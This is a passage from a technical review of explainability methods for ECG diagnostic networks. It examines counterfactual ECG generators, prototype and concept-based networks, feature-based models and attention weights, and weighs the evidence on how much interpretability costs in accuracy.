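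The researchers trained the autoencoder on 864,051 median beats and tried the method on three classifiers and eight diagnoses. When they generated ECGs with a stronger prediction of first-degree AV block, the PR interval lengthened. For left bundle branch block, the QRS complex widened and the T wave grew taller. The method also helped to explain why a classifier had missed a right bundle branch block that a physician had identified. The generated ECGs showed that the classifier associated this diagnosis with a higher S wave in V1 than the patient had.

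Some searches failed. For one patient with a large P wave, the method could not raise the probability of atrial fibrillation above 0.4, because it shrank the P wave without removing it. Vessies and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the changes. With the simplest classifier, the method also couldn't raise the probability of low QRS voltage. A failed search is hard to interpret, since the prediction may shift only when the ECG is changed in an unusual way, or the search may have tried only changes that were too small. Medical professionals checked that the generated ECGs looked realistic and had the expected features, but the paper doesn't report how many professionals took part or how they rated the ECGs.

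### GCX and whole recordings

Both of these methods work on median beats, which can't show an irregular rhythm. *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024) introduced GCX, which generates several seconds of ECG. Its generator, StyleGAN2, was trained alongside a second network that learned to distinguish generated examples from real ones, and each network improved in response to the other. For each ECG, GCX produces one version with a higher prediction and one with a lower one.

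The researchers explained eight models, trained on PTB-XL and a second public collection of 238,262 ECGs. Six of the models estimated a simple measurement in lead II, such as the height of the T wave or the PR interval, and each measurement moved in the right direction. This is a useful check because the answer is known. However, the researchers don't report in the main text whether the other measurements stayed the same, as they should have.

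The seventh model estimated blood potassium. For higher estimates, GCX drew taller T waves, a longer PR interval and a wider QRS complex. For lower ones, it drew flatter T waves, taller P waves and a lowered ST segment. These are all textbook signs of high or low potassium. By contrast, a Saliency heatmap of the same model mainly marked the T wave. GCX did not show slow rhythms or conduction disturbances, which high potassium can also cause. The eighth model detected atrial fibrillation. As its output rose from 0.01 to 0.92, the P waves faded and the beats became irregular.

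GCX comes from Medical AI, a company whose founder and employees co-wrote the paper. No clinicians evaluated the results. The company's later papers, including *CoFE* (Jang, Song and Jo, 2025), cover the same two conditions. Independent groups have not yet shown that the method works as well on a condition without textbook signs.

Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, used a classifier's gradients to steer those steps, so that the result was realistic and likely to get the desired prediction. They tested this on images, including photographs of faces. Arends and colleagues mention diffusion models among the methods that have begun to produce recognisable ECG changes, but the study they cite, by Wouters and colleagues, used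 an autoencoder. The evidence for ECGs therefore comes mainly from the older generators.

### Borrowing pieces of real ECGs

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar ECG that the model correctly classified as normal and copies pieces of it into the patient's ECG, so it doesn't need a generator. It tries different combinations of leads and time segments to find the smallest set that changes the prediction to "normal".

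Li and colleagues applied the software to the Brazilian network of Ribeiro and colleagues. On 149 abnormal ECGs, it replaced an average of 2.93 segments per ECG. Li and colleagues consider this more comprehensible than SHAP, which gives thousands of scores, and LIME, which they set to list ten features. But a shorter list isn't necessarily easier to understand, and LIME can also produce one if the setting is changed.

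In a second, more informative test, the researchers took the replacement that had corrected one misclassified normal ECG and applied it to others with the same error. It corrected between 43% and 58% of them, depending on the diagnosis. The network therefore seems to make some of its mistakes for similar reasons, though it may also respond to the pasted segments themselves.

An ECG assembled from real segments can still be unrealistic. In one case, the software pasted in a flat line from a poor recording. In another, it removed a left bundle branch block but created an AV block. The segments come from other people, so they may also not fit the patient's heartbeat.

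### Does the picture show the model or the generator?

One clear advantage of a counterfactual over a heatmap is that anyone with access to the model can run the changed ECG and confirm that the prediction changes. But this tests only the combined effect of all the changes. The generator may have altered many details, and the most noticeable one may not be what changed the prediction. If the most noticeable change is in the P wave, for example, a developer can test it by copying only the altered P wave into the original ECG and running the model again.

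The starting point can also differ from the real ECG. In Wouters and colleagues' patients, the ECGs redrawn by the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.86 with the originals, so they shared about 74% of the variation. If a model relies on details that the autoencoder drops, its output may differ for the redrawn ECG even before any deliberate change. Vessies and colleagues measure distance from the redrawn ECG, so their formula doesn't account for the lost detail.

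A generator can even hide a fault. Pahde and colleagues planted an artefact in ECGs, and a network learned to use it as a sign of left ventricular hypertrophy. A generator trained only on clean ECGs couldn't draw that artefact. To raise the predicted probability of hypertrophy, it would have to change something else, perhaps by making the R waves taller. The cardiologist would then see a textbook sign of hypertrophy and no evidence that the network relied on the artefact.

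Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the changed ECGs may conflict with medical knowledge if a model relies on artefacts, and they conclude that GCX is most useful for well-trained models. For an auditor, however, GCX is most useful for poorly trained models, because an audit should reveal such conflicts.

In atrial fibrillation, it is hard to tell whether a change in the ECG comes from the generator or reflects something the model learned to respond to. In the 2024 paper, the shape of the QRS complex varied from beat to beat as the predicted probability rose, and the researchers interpreted this as typical of the condition. Jang and Jo (2026) are more cautious about a similar result in *ExECG*. Their changed ECG raised the probability from 0.0005 to 0.7712, but it also had irregular wave shapes that they could not attribute directly to atrial fibrillation. Their reading is more convincing,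 because atrial fibrillation mainly disturbs the timing of the QRS complexes rather than their shape.

One check would be to repeat the search with a network that has random weights. If the P waves fade again, the generator tends to produce that change whatever the model has learned.

### Several changes and several answers

Generators learn which features occur together in patients, which keeps their ECGs realistic but makes their explanations less specific. When GCX raises the potassium estimate, the T wave, PR interval and QRS complex all change, and the model might be using only one of them. A developer could run the model on all eight combinations of these three changes and use Shapley values to calculate how much each change contributes to the estimate. However, some combinations may produce the kind of unnatural ECG that the generator was meant to avoid.

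*TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the features in advance by assigning its autoencoder's factors to three groups, for blood supply, heart structure and electrical conduction, and penalising overlap between the groups. This can't fully separate features within a group, such as the PR interval and QRS width, which both concern conduction.

The same ECG can also have several correct counterfactuals. In the toy model used earlier, the output rises with the total ST elevation in two leads until the total reaches 1 mm. To get an output of 0.5 for a patient with no elevation, we can add 0.5 mm to either lead or 0.25 mm to each. A search that minimises squared distance adds 0.25 mm to each. A search that changes as few leads as possible, as in the approach of Li and colleagues, adds 0.5 mm to one lead. A doctor who sees only that counterfactual may conclude that the model ignores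 the other lead.

### A change in the model is not a change in the patient

Making the T wave taller raises the model's potassium estimate but doesn't change the potassium in the blood. It is a mistake to assume that whatever changes the prediction would also change the patient's condition. Clinicians can easily avoid this mistake with potassium, because they know that potassium affects the T wave and not the reverse, but it is easier to make when the model predicts survival. Wouters and colleagues found that a long PR interval was associated with a worse outcome, and they suggest a mechanism, since correcting slow conduction can help the ventricle fill. Their study doesn't show that shortening the interval would help a given patient. The cardiologists who tested the AF'fective app made this kind of mistake.

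Jang and colleagues also propose generating a "healthy state" ECG for a patient who has no earlier recording, so that doctors can compare it with the current one. This seems risky because doctors look at an old ECG to find out what is new, and a generated one contains no information about the patient's past. If a patient has had an unusual but harmless T wave for twenty years, the generated ECG might show a normal one, and the doctor could mistake the difference for a new problem.

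### What clinicians have made of changed ECGs

Li and colleagues collected the most detailed ratings. They asked seven clinicians to rate how much each changed ECG made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The mean rating was 3.69, with the highest for right bundle branch block (4.04) and the lowest for slow sinus rhythm (3.11). The paper gives the number of cases as both 47 and 60, and its acknowledgements list nine participating clinicians rather than seven, including one co-author.

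Slow sinus rhythm scored low because the experts objected that some of the changed ECGs were still too slow to be normal. In two of the four cases that most raters found misleading, the heart rate was about 50 beats per minute both before and after the change. Yet the network had called the changed ECGs normal, so the explanations may have correctly shown that it was using something other than the rate, or that the rate was so close to the network's cut-off that a tiny change was enough. When experts rate explanations by how plausible they look, they can mark one down for accurately showing a fault in the network.

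The questionnaire included no heatmaps. The 3.69 is not comparable with the rating that three clinicians gave to infarction heatmaps, because the questions, scales, models and diagnoses were all different. Beck and John's small survey comes closest to a direct comparison. Its respondents preferred the heatmap, but it measured only preference.

Li and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that counterfactuals for signals such as ECGs improve clinicians' understanding and trust. They cite two imaging studies as evidence that counterfactuals do this for images, but one of them, *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), was designed for people without medical expertise. Li and colleagues' questionnaire used only ECGs that the network had classified correctly, so it didn't test whether a changed ECG would help a doctor notice a wrong prediction.

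## Can an ECG network be built so that it needs no separate heatmap?

In several ECG networks, the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the diagnosis. Prototype networks are the best tested of these, and they are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks for diagnoses that cardiologists can read from the tracing. But each design leaves some of its calculation unexplained, and a few designs still need a heatmap to explain that part.

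### Rudin's rule and the main objection to it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is "likely to perpetuate bad practices" and that developers should build models people can understand directly. Because such a model is its own explanation, it avoids a problem with heatmaps, which are calculated in addition to the model's output and can misrepresent the model.

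*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this condition.

The main objection is that patients might get worse diagnoses. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, models that are simple enough to understand can't adequately represent many real problems. The paper cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

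The two sides mostly disagree about the burden of proof. Rudin's rule allows a black box that is clearly more accurate, and Watson and colleagues' argument gives no reason to prefer a black box without that advantage. A developer can show that the interpretable models tried so far have not matched a black box, but can't prove that none ever will. The useful evidence therefore comes from comparing both kinds of model on the same data.

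*No silver bullet* points out that the word "interpretable" has no rigorous definition. For example, *Clinically Aligned Explainable AI Improves Myocardial Infarction Detection Using Multi-Lead Electrocardiography* calls its network "clinically interpretable", but the explanations are Grad-CAM heatmaps, which Rudin wants to avoid.

### Comparing an ECG with stored examples

A prototype network bases its diagnosis on how closely a new ECG resembles stored examples. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) applied the idea to single heartbeats. One of its prototypes was a premature ventricular beat followed by a long pause. Two cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful.

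Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, extended the approach to all 71 labels in PTB-XL. A convolutional network first converts the ECG into a list of numbers, or vector, for each short stretch of time. It then compares these vectors with the prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind:

S(z, p) = a · (z · p) / (|z| |p|)

Here z is the vector computed from the new ECG, p is the prototype and a is a constant. The similarity S is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. A final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each diagnosis. Training also replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar training example that has the right label, so a doctor can look at the ECG that each prototype came from.

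Two physicians sorted the labels into three groups according to how a doctor would recognise them, and each group got its own branch of the network. The table compares the AUROC, averaged over labels, with that of ordinary networks trained on the same labels:

| Branch | Labels | What one prototype covers | Ordinary network | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | The whole recording | 0.940 | 0.906 |
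| Wave shape | 52 | About 0.94 seconds, all leads | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| Global changes, such as electrolyte disturbances | 3 | The whole recording, all leads | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| All together | 71 | – | 0.925 | 0.913 |

Training minimises a sum of five terms:

L = L(prediction) + λ₁L(cluster) + λ₂L(separate) + λ₃L(diversity) + λ₄L(contrast)

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The cluster term pulls each ECG towards at least one prototype for a diagnosis the patient has, and the separation term pushes it away from prototypes for other diagnoses. The diversity term discourages duplicate prototypes. The contrast term, which is new in ProtoECGNet, keeps two prototypes close together if their diagnoses often occur in the same patients. Adding this term raised the AUROC across all 71 labels from 0.886 to 0.913.

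The remaining gap of 0.012 comes mainly from rare diagnoses, a handful of which have only one positive ECG in the test set. When common diagnoses are given more weight in the average, the prototype network scores 0.907 and the ordinary one 0.908. Sethi and colleagues call these results statistically comparable because the confidence intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, but a difference of 0.001 would hardly matter to a doctor. The comparison slightly favours ProtoECGNet because it combines three networks, while the ordinary model is a single network. The best combination of ordinary networks in an earlier PTB-XL benchmark reached 0.929 on the unweighted average.

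A cardiologist and an internist rated every prototype from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 for how well a prototype represented its diagnosis and 4.48 for clarity, while the internist's averaged 3.59 and 4.73. They saw no new ECGs or predictions, so the ratings show that the stored examples are mostly good but don't test whether the network matches patients to them sensibly. The averages also exclude ECGs that the physicians considered mislabelled. An advantage of prototypes is that developers can inspect them for such errors before anyone uses the model on patients.

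### What makes two ECGs similar?

ProtoECGNet matched part of one patient's ECG with part of a training ECG showing an infarction of the front wall and septum. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the match was based on ST elevation in leads such as V2 to V4, but they had to infer this from the picture, just as a cardiologist has to guess what a heatmap's colour refers to. The match might also be based on a heart rate, filter setting or noisy lead that the two ECGs share. A developer could check by flattening the ST segments in V2 to V4 and seeing whether the similarity falls.

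Arends and colleagues suggest that prototypes could help explanations go beyond showing a location to showing the effect of a change or naming a feature. A matching pair of ECGs does not do either by itself.

Another reason for doubt is that the contrast term used in training pulls prototypes together when their diagnoses occur in the same patients, whether or not the ECGs look alike. Similarity in the network's learned space therefore partly reflects which diseases occur together in PTB-XL, not just how similar the ECGs would look to a cardiologist.

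In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem with ProtoECGNet, which some of them helped to develop. The network's deeper layers combine information from a much wider stretch of the ECG than the 0.94 seconds it highlights. Their new version cuts the recording into 19 overlapping one-second windows and processes each separately, so the highlighted window contains everything the network used for that comparison. However, one second may be too short to capture a rhythm that develops over several beats.

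ProtoSSL also learns its prototypes differently. It first learns 1,000 of them from unlabelled ECGs, by training the network to give similar results for different recordings of the same patient. It then assigns them to diagnoses and replaces each with a real example. Seven final-year medical students compared the result with a network that had learned its prototypes from labelled ECGs, much as ProtoECGNet does. They judged 20 cases covering four familiar diagnoses:

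| | Learned from unlabelled ECGs | Learned from labelled ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Prototype rated a good example of the diagnosis | 91% | 66% |
| Match with the patient's ECG rated convincing | 83% | 68% |

The students found the more accurate network's explanations less convincing. All seven must have favoured the less accurate network on both ratings, since the reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest the test can give with seven people. They rejected about a third of the more accurate network's matches, even though both networks were right in every case. This is direct evidence that a network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgement.

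The study left out wrong predictions, so it can't show whether prototypes help anyone notice them. Even a wrong diagnosis comes with a real ECG from a patient who has that disease, which may make it more persuasive. Nicolson and colleagues tested a fetal-age model with this kind of explanation, which raised clinicians' confidence slightly without significantly reducing their errors.

The matching pair is also only a small part of the calculation. ProtoSSL has 14 prototypes for each of 71 labels, so it calculates 994 similarities for every ECG, and its final layer can use all of them for any diagnosis. That layer gives the most weight to the prototypes assigned to the diagnosis, but a complete explanation would still have to list all 994 weighted similarities.

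### Predicting named findings first

A concept-based network first estimates findings that a doctor would recognise and then calculates the diagnosis from them alone. Suppose that c₁ is the probability that P waves are absent, c₂ is the probability that the rhythm is irregular, and the score for atrial fibrillation is

z = −6 + 4c₁ + 5c₂

If c₁ is 0.90 and c₂ is 0.95, z is 2.35 and the probability of atrial fibrillation is 91%. A cardiologist who sees clear P waves can correct the model by changing c₁ to 0, which lowers the probability to 22%, whereas a heatmap doesn't allow this kind of correction.

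*xECGArch* (Goettling, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 network by Jo and colleagues that has separate modules for findings such as the presence of P waves and irregular intervals between beats. The network detected atrial fibrillation with 98.9% accuracy on data from four sources. That accuracy can't be compared with results on other data, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary network would have done better on the same ECGs. Each module is also a neural network, and Jo and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, to explain it. The doctor learns which finding led to the diagnosis but still needs a heatmap to see where in the ECG the finding came from.

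The estimated findings can also carry hidden information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the P-wave module gives 0.95 for patients recorded on an emergency department's machine and 0.85 for everyone else. A doctor would read both values as "no P waves", but the final layer can use the difference to identify the machine. If the modules and the final layer are trained together, training will push the modules towards such differences whenever they improve the predictions.

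One test is to round every finding to yes or no before calculating the diagnosis. If accuracy drops sharply, the exact values carried information beyond the named findings, though some of the drop may come from losing legitimate information about borderline cases. Training each module only on cardiologists' labels reduces the risk of carrying extra information, but cardiologists have to label thousands of ECGs for every finding.

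### Starting from measured intervals and amplitudes

Another approach is to keep the older software's measurements but replace its written rules with a model that learns from data. Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues (2023) did this in *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction*, using data from 7,313 patients with chest pain. They selected 73 features from 554 measurements and tried ten types of classifier. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On 3,287 patients from other sites, its AUROC for detecting a blocked artery was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for practising clinicians and 0.75 for commercial ECG software.

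These results show that a model can outperform doctors at a difficult task without using the raw voltages. All ten classifiers used the same 73 measurements, so it is unclear whether a network trained on the same patients' raw ECGs would have done better or worse.

The random forest isn't readable either, so Al-Zaiti and colleagues still needed a separate method, SHAP, to find out which features mattered. But SHAP divided the credit among 73 named measurements instead of 60,000 voltages. The most influential included slight ST depression in V1 and V2 and flattened T waves in I and aVL, which a cardiologist can look for on the tracing. Others, such as the angle between the directions of the QRS complex and the T wave, are harder to check by eye.

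Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz note that models of this kind need less data and are easier to interpret, but can't use anything that the measurements leave out. These models also depend on accurate measurements. The random forest missed 28 blocked arteries at the other sites. Of those 28 patients' ECGs, 13 had noise or a wandering baseline, and 14 had low voltages. Poor measurements may have caused some of these errors. However, 24 of the 28 ECGs showed no diagnostic changes in the ST segment or T wave, so a neural network might have missed many of the blocked arteries too.

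### Separating wave shape from rhythm

xECGArch restricts how much of the ECG each part of the model can combine. It detects atrial fibrillation from lead II with two convolutional networks of nine layers each. The stretch of ECG that can affect one value in the last layer, called the receptive field, is

r = 1 + Σ over layers l of (k_l − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_(l−1))

where k is the length of a layer's filters and s is the number of samples that they move at each step. Two layers with filters seven samples long and steps of two samples give 1 + 6 + 12 = 19 samples. Goettling and colleagues chose filters and steps that gave the short-term network a receptive field of 0.6 seconds, about one heartbeat, and the long-term network one of ten seconds. The first should therefore learn wave shapes and the second can learn rhythm.

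On 986 test ECGs, the short-term network was 94.0% accurate, the long-term one 95.0% and the weighted combination 95.3%. The combination therefore got only about three more ECGs right than the long-term network. Goettling and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that the two networks use different information, but averaging two similar networks often helps a little too.

The separation is also incomplete. The short-term network averages its last layer over the whole recording, so it could estimate the heart rate from how often QRS complexes occur. The long-term network could also use the shape of the P wave.

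Goettling and colleagues still needed heatmaps to see what each network had learned, so they compared 13 attribution methods with a perturbation test. They altered the highest-ranked samples in two ways, either drawing a straight line across the gap or setting the samples to zero. A higher score means that the model's errors rose faster:

| Method | Short-term, straight line | Long-term, straight line | Short-term, zero | Long-term, zero |
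|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.546 | 0.817 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.270 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.712 |
| Random order | 0.129 | 0.087 | 0.252 | 0.303 |

Deep Taylor decomposition is a relative of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation that shows only evidence for the prediction. It was the best method on average with straight lines, but with zeros it was no better than random order, and Gradient times Input ranked first.

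It is unsurprising that Gradient times Input did well in the second test, because its scores estimate how much the output would change if each voltage were set to zero, and the test set voltages to zero. Goettling and colleagues prefer the straight-line test because drawing lines at random places hardly affected the networks until about 70% of the samples had changed. That is a good reason, but the reversal shows how much a method's ranking can depend on the test.

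### Training a network to look in the right place

Developers can also try to influence what a network uses. If experts mark the relevant part of each training ECG, the training can penalise gradients everywhere else:

L = L(prediction) + λ · Σ over unmarked points of (∂f/∂x)²

No published ECG study seems to have done this with regions marked by experts. The method is likely to improve the heatmap, because the penalty applies to the same gradients that a Saliency heatmap shows, but it may not improve the network's reasoning as much. Suppose a network's output jumps when the noise in an unmarked stretch exceeds a threshold. On nearly every ECG, the noise is well above or well below the threshold, so a tiny change doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. The penalty is then close to zero, even if the noise determines the diagnosis.

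A model's behaviour can also improve while its heatmap looks worse. When Pahde and colleagues penalised gradients on their planted artefact, false positives fell but the artefact's share of the heatmap score rose.

Also, experts can mark only the signs they know, so a network trained to ignore everything else could miss a real signal that nobody has described.

The closest ECG experiment used preliminary tasks instead of markings. In *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*, Zannini, Hammer and colleagues (2026) first trained xECGArch's long-term network to estimate how much the intervals between beats varied, and its short-term network to find P waves. They then trained both networks to detect atrial fibrillation, keeping the weights of some layers fixed.

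Freezing more layers of the long-term network concentrated its heatmaps on the R peaks. The ratio of the score at the R peaks to the score outside the QRS complex rose from 7.4 in the original network to 40.4 with eight frozen layers, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.0%.

In this case, the network's behaviour seems to have changed along with its heatmaps. With eight frozen layers, it wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in 18% of the people who didn't have it. These people's heartbeats were much more irregular than those of the people it classified correctly. This suggests that the network had come to rely heavily on irregularity, which also occurs in other conditions, and that this cruder rule made its heatmaps clearer.

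Freezing fewer layers avoided most of the loss. Freezing five layers in one network and four in the other gave 96.0% accuracy, slightly better than the original xECGArch. Zannini and colleagues call this result exploratory because they picked the best of many combinations. They also warn that their heatmaps are not direct evidence of which features the networks used.

### Why attention weights are not enough

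Some ECG networks contain an attention layer, which gives each moment a weight and adds up the results:

output = Σ α(t) · v(t), where the weights α(t) add up to 1

Here v(t) is the vector that earlier layers calculate for moment t. The network uses these weights in its calculation, which is why someone might draw them over the ECG as an explanation. *Cardiologist-level interpretable knowledge-fused deep neural network for automatic arrhythmia diagnosis*, for example, describes its attention layer as indicating the model's focus.

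A weight alone doesn't show how much a moment contributes to the score, because the contribution also depends on v(t). Suppose the T wave would add 0.1 to the score without weighting and has a weight of 0.9, while the P-wave region would add 5 and has a weight of 0.1. After weighting, the T wave adds 0.09 and the P-wave region adds 0.5, which is about 85% of their total. A picture of the weights would still highlight the T wave.

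The vector v(t) may also contain information from elsewhere in the ECG. In the arrhythmia network, a layer before the attention layer passes information both forwards and backwards along the recording. A high weight on one T wave could therefore reflect an early beat several seconds away. A simple check is to make all the weights equal. If the predictions hardly change, the weights can't explain them.

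The same network has a more transparent part, a separate module that uses medical knowledge to correct some of the neural network's predictions, including those for fast and slow sinus rhythm. For a diagnosis defined by a number, a written rule is easier to check than any picture of the network's weights.

### Where interpretability costs accuracy

The cost depends on both the task and the design, and for many combinations nobody has made the comparison that Rudin's rule requires.

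| Task and design | Evidence from the same data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 71 ECG diagnoses, prototypes | AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.925 for an ordinary network | Small |
| Structural heart disease, prototypes | No loss with enough prototypes and training ECGs | Small |
| Atrial fibrillation, named findings | No comparison with an ordinary network | Unknown |
| Blocked artery, measured features | No comparison with a network that uses the raw ECG | Unknown |
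| Patient's sex, a few measured features | 73% accuracy, compared with 89% for a network | Large |

The second row comes from Song and colleagues, who compared ProtoSSL with a version that had the same encoder and training but no prototypes. With 14 prototypes per label, ProtoSSL performed worse on four of six datasets, mostly by a modest amount. On a dataset of structural heart disease, which doctors normally diagnose by ultrasound, it matched the other version when it had 83 prototypes per label and at least 8,000 training ECGs. But each prediction then depended on 996 similarities instead of 168, which made the full explanation about six times as long.

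The last row resembles the experiment by Hicks and colleagues, whose logistic regression used only a few measurements of the QRS complex. More measurements might have closed some of the gap, but they could not have included a sign that nobody knows how to measure. Concept-based networks have the same limit because someone has to name each finding first.

Shaulian and colleagues consider interpretability particularly important for conditions that doctors don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG. For these conditions, prototypes can be accurate but are as hard to judge as heatmaps. If the network shows a cardiologist a similar ECG from another patient who had a low ejection fraction, the cardiologist can't tell whether the similarity has anything to do with the heart's pumping. The medical students' favourable ratings don't apply here, because the students judged only diagnoses with well-known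 signs.

A compromise is to have a neural network learn the measurements and then use them in a simple model, as FactorECG does. However, one learned factor can combine several clinical features.
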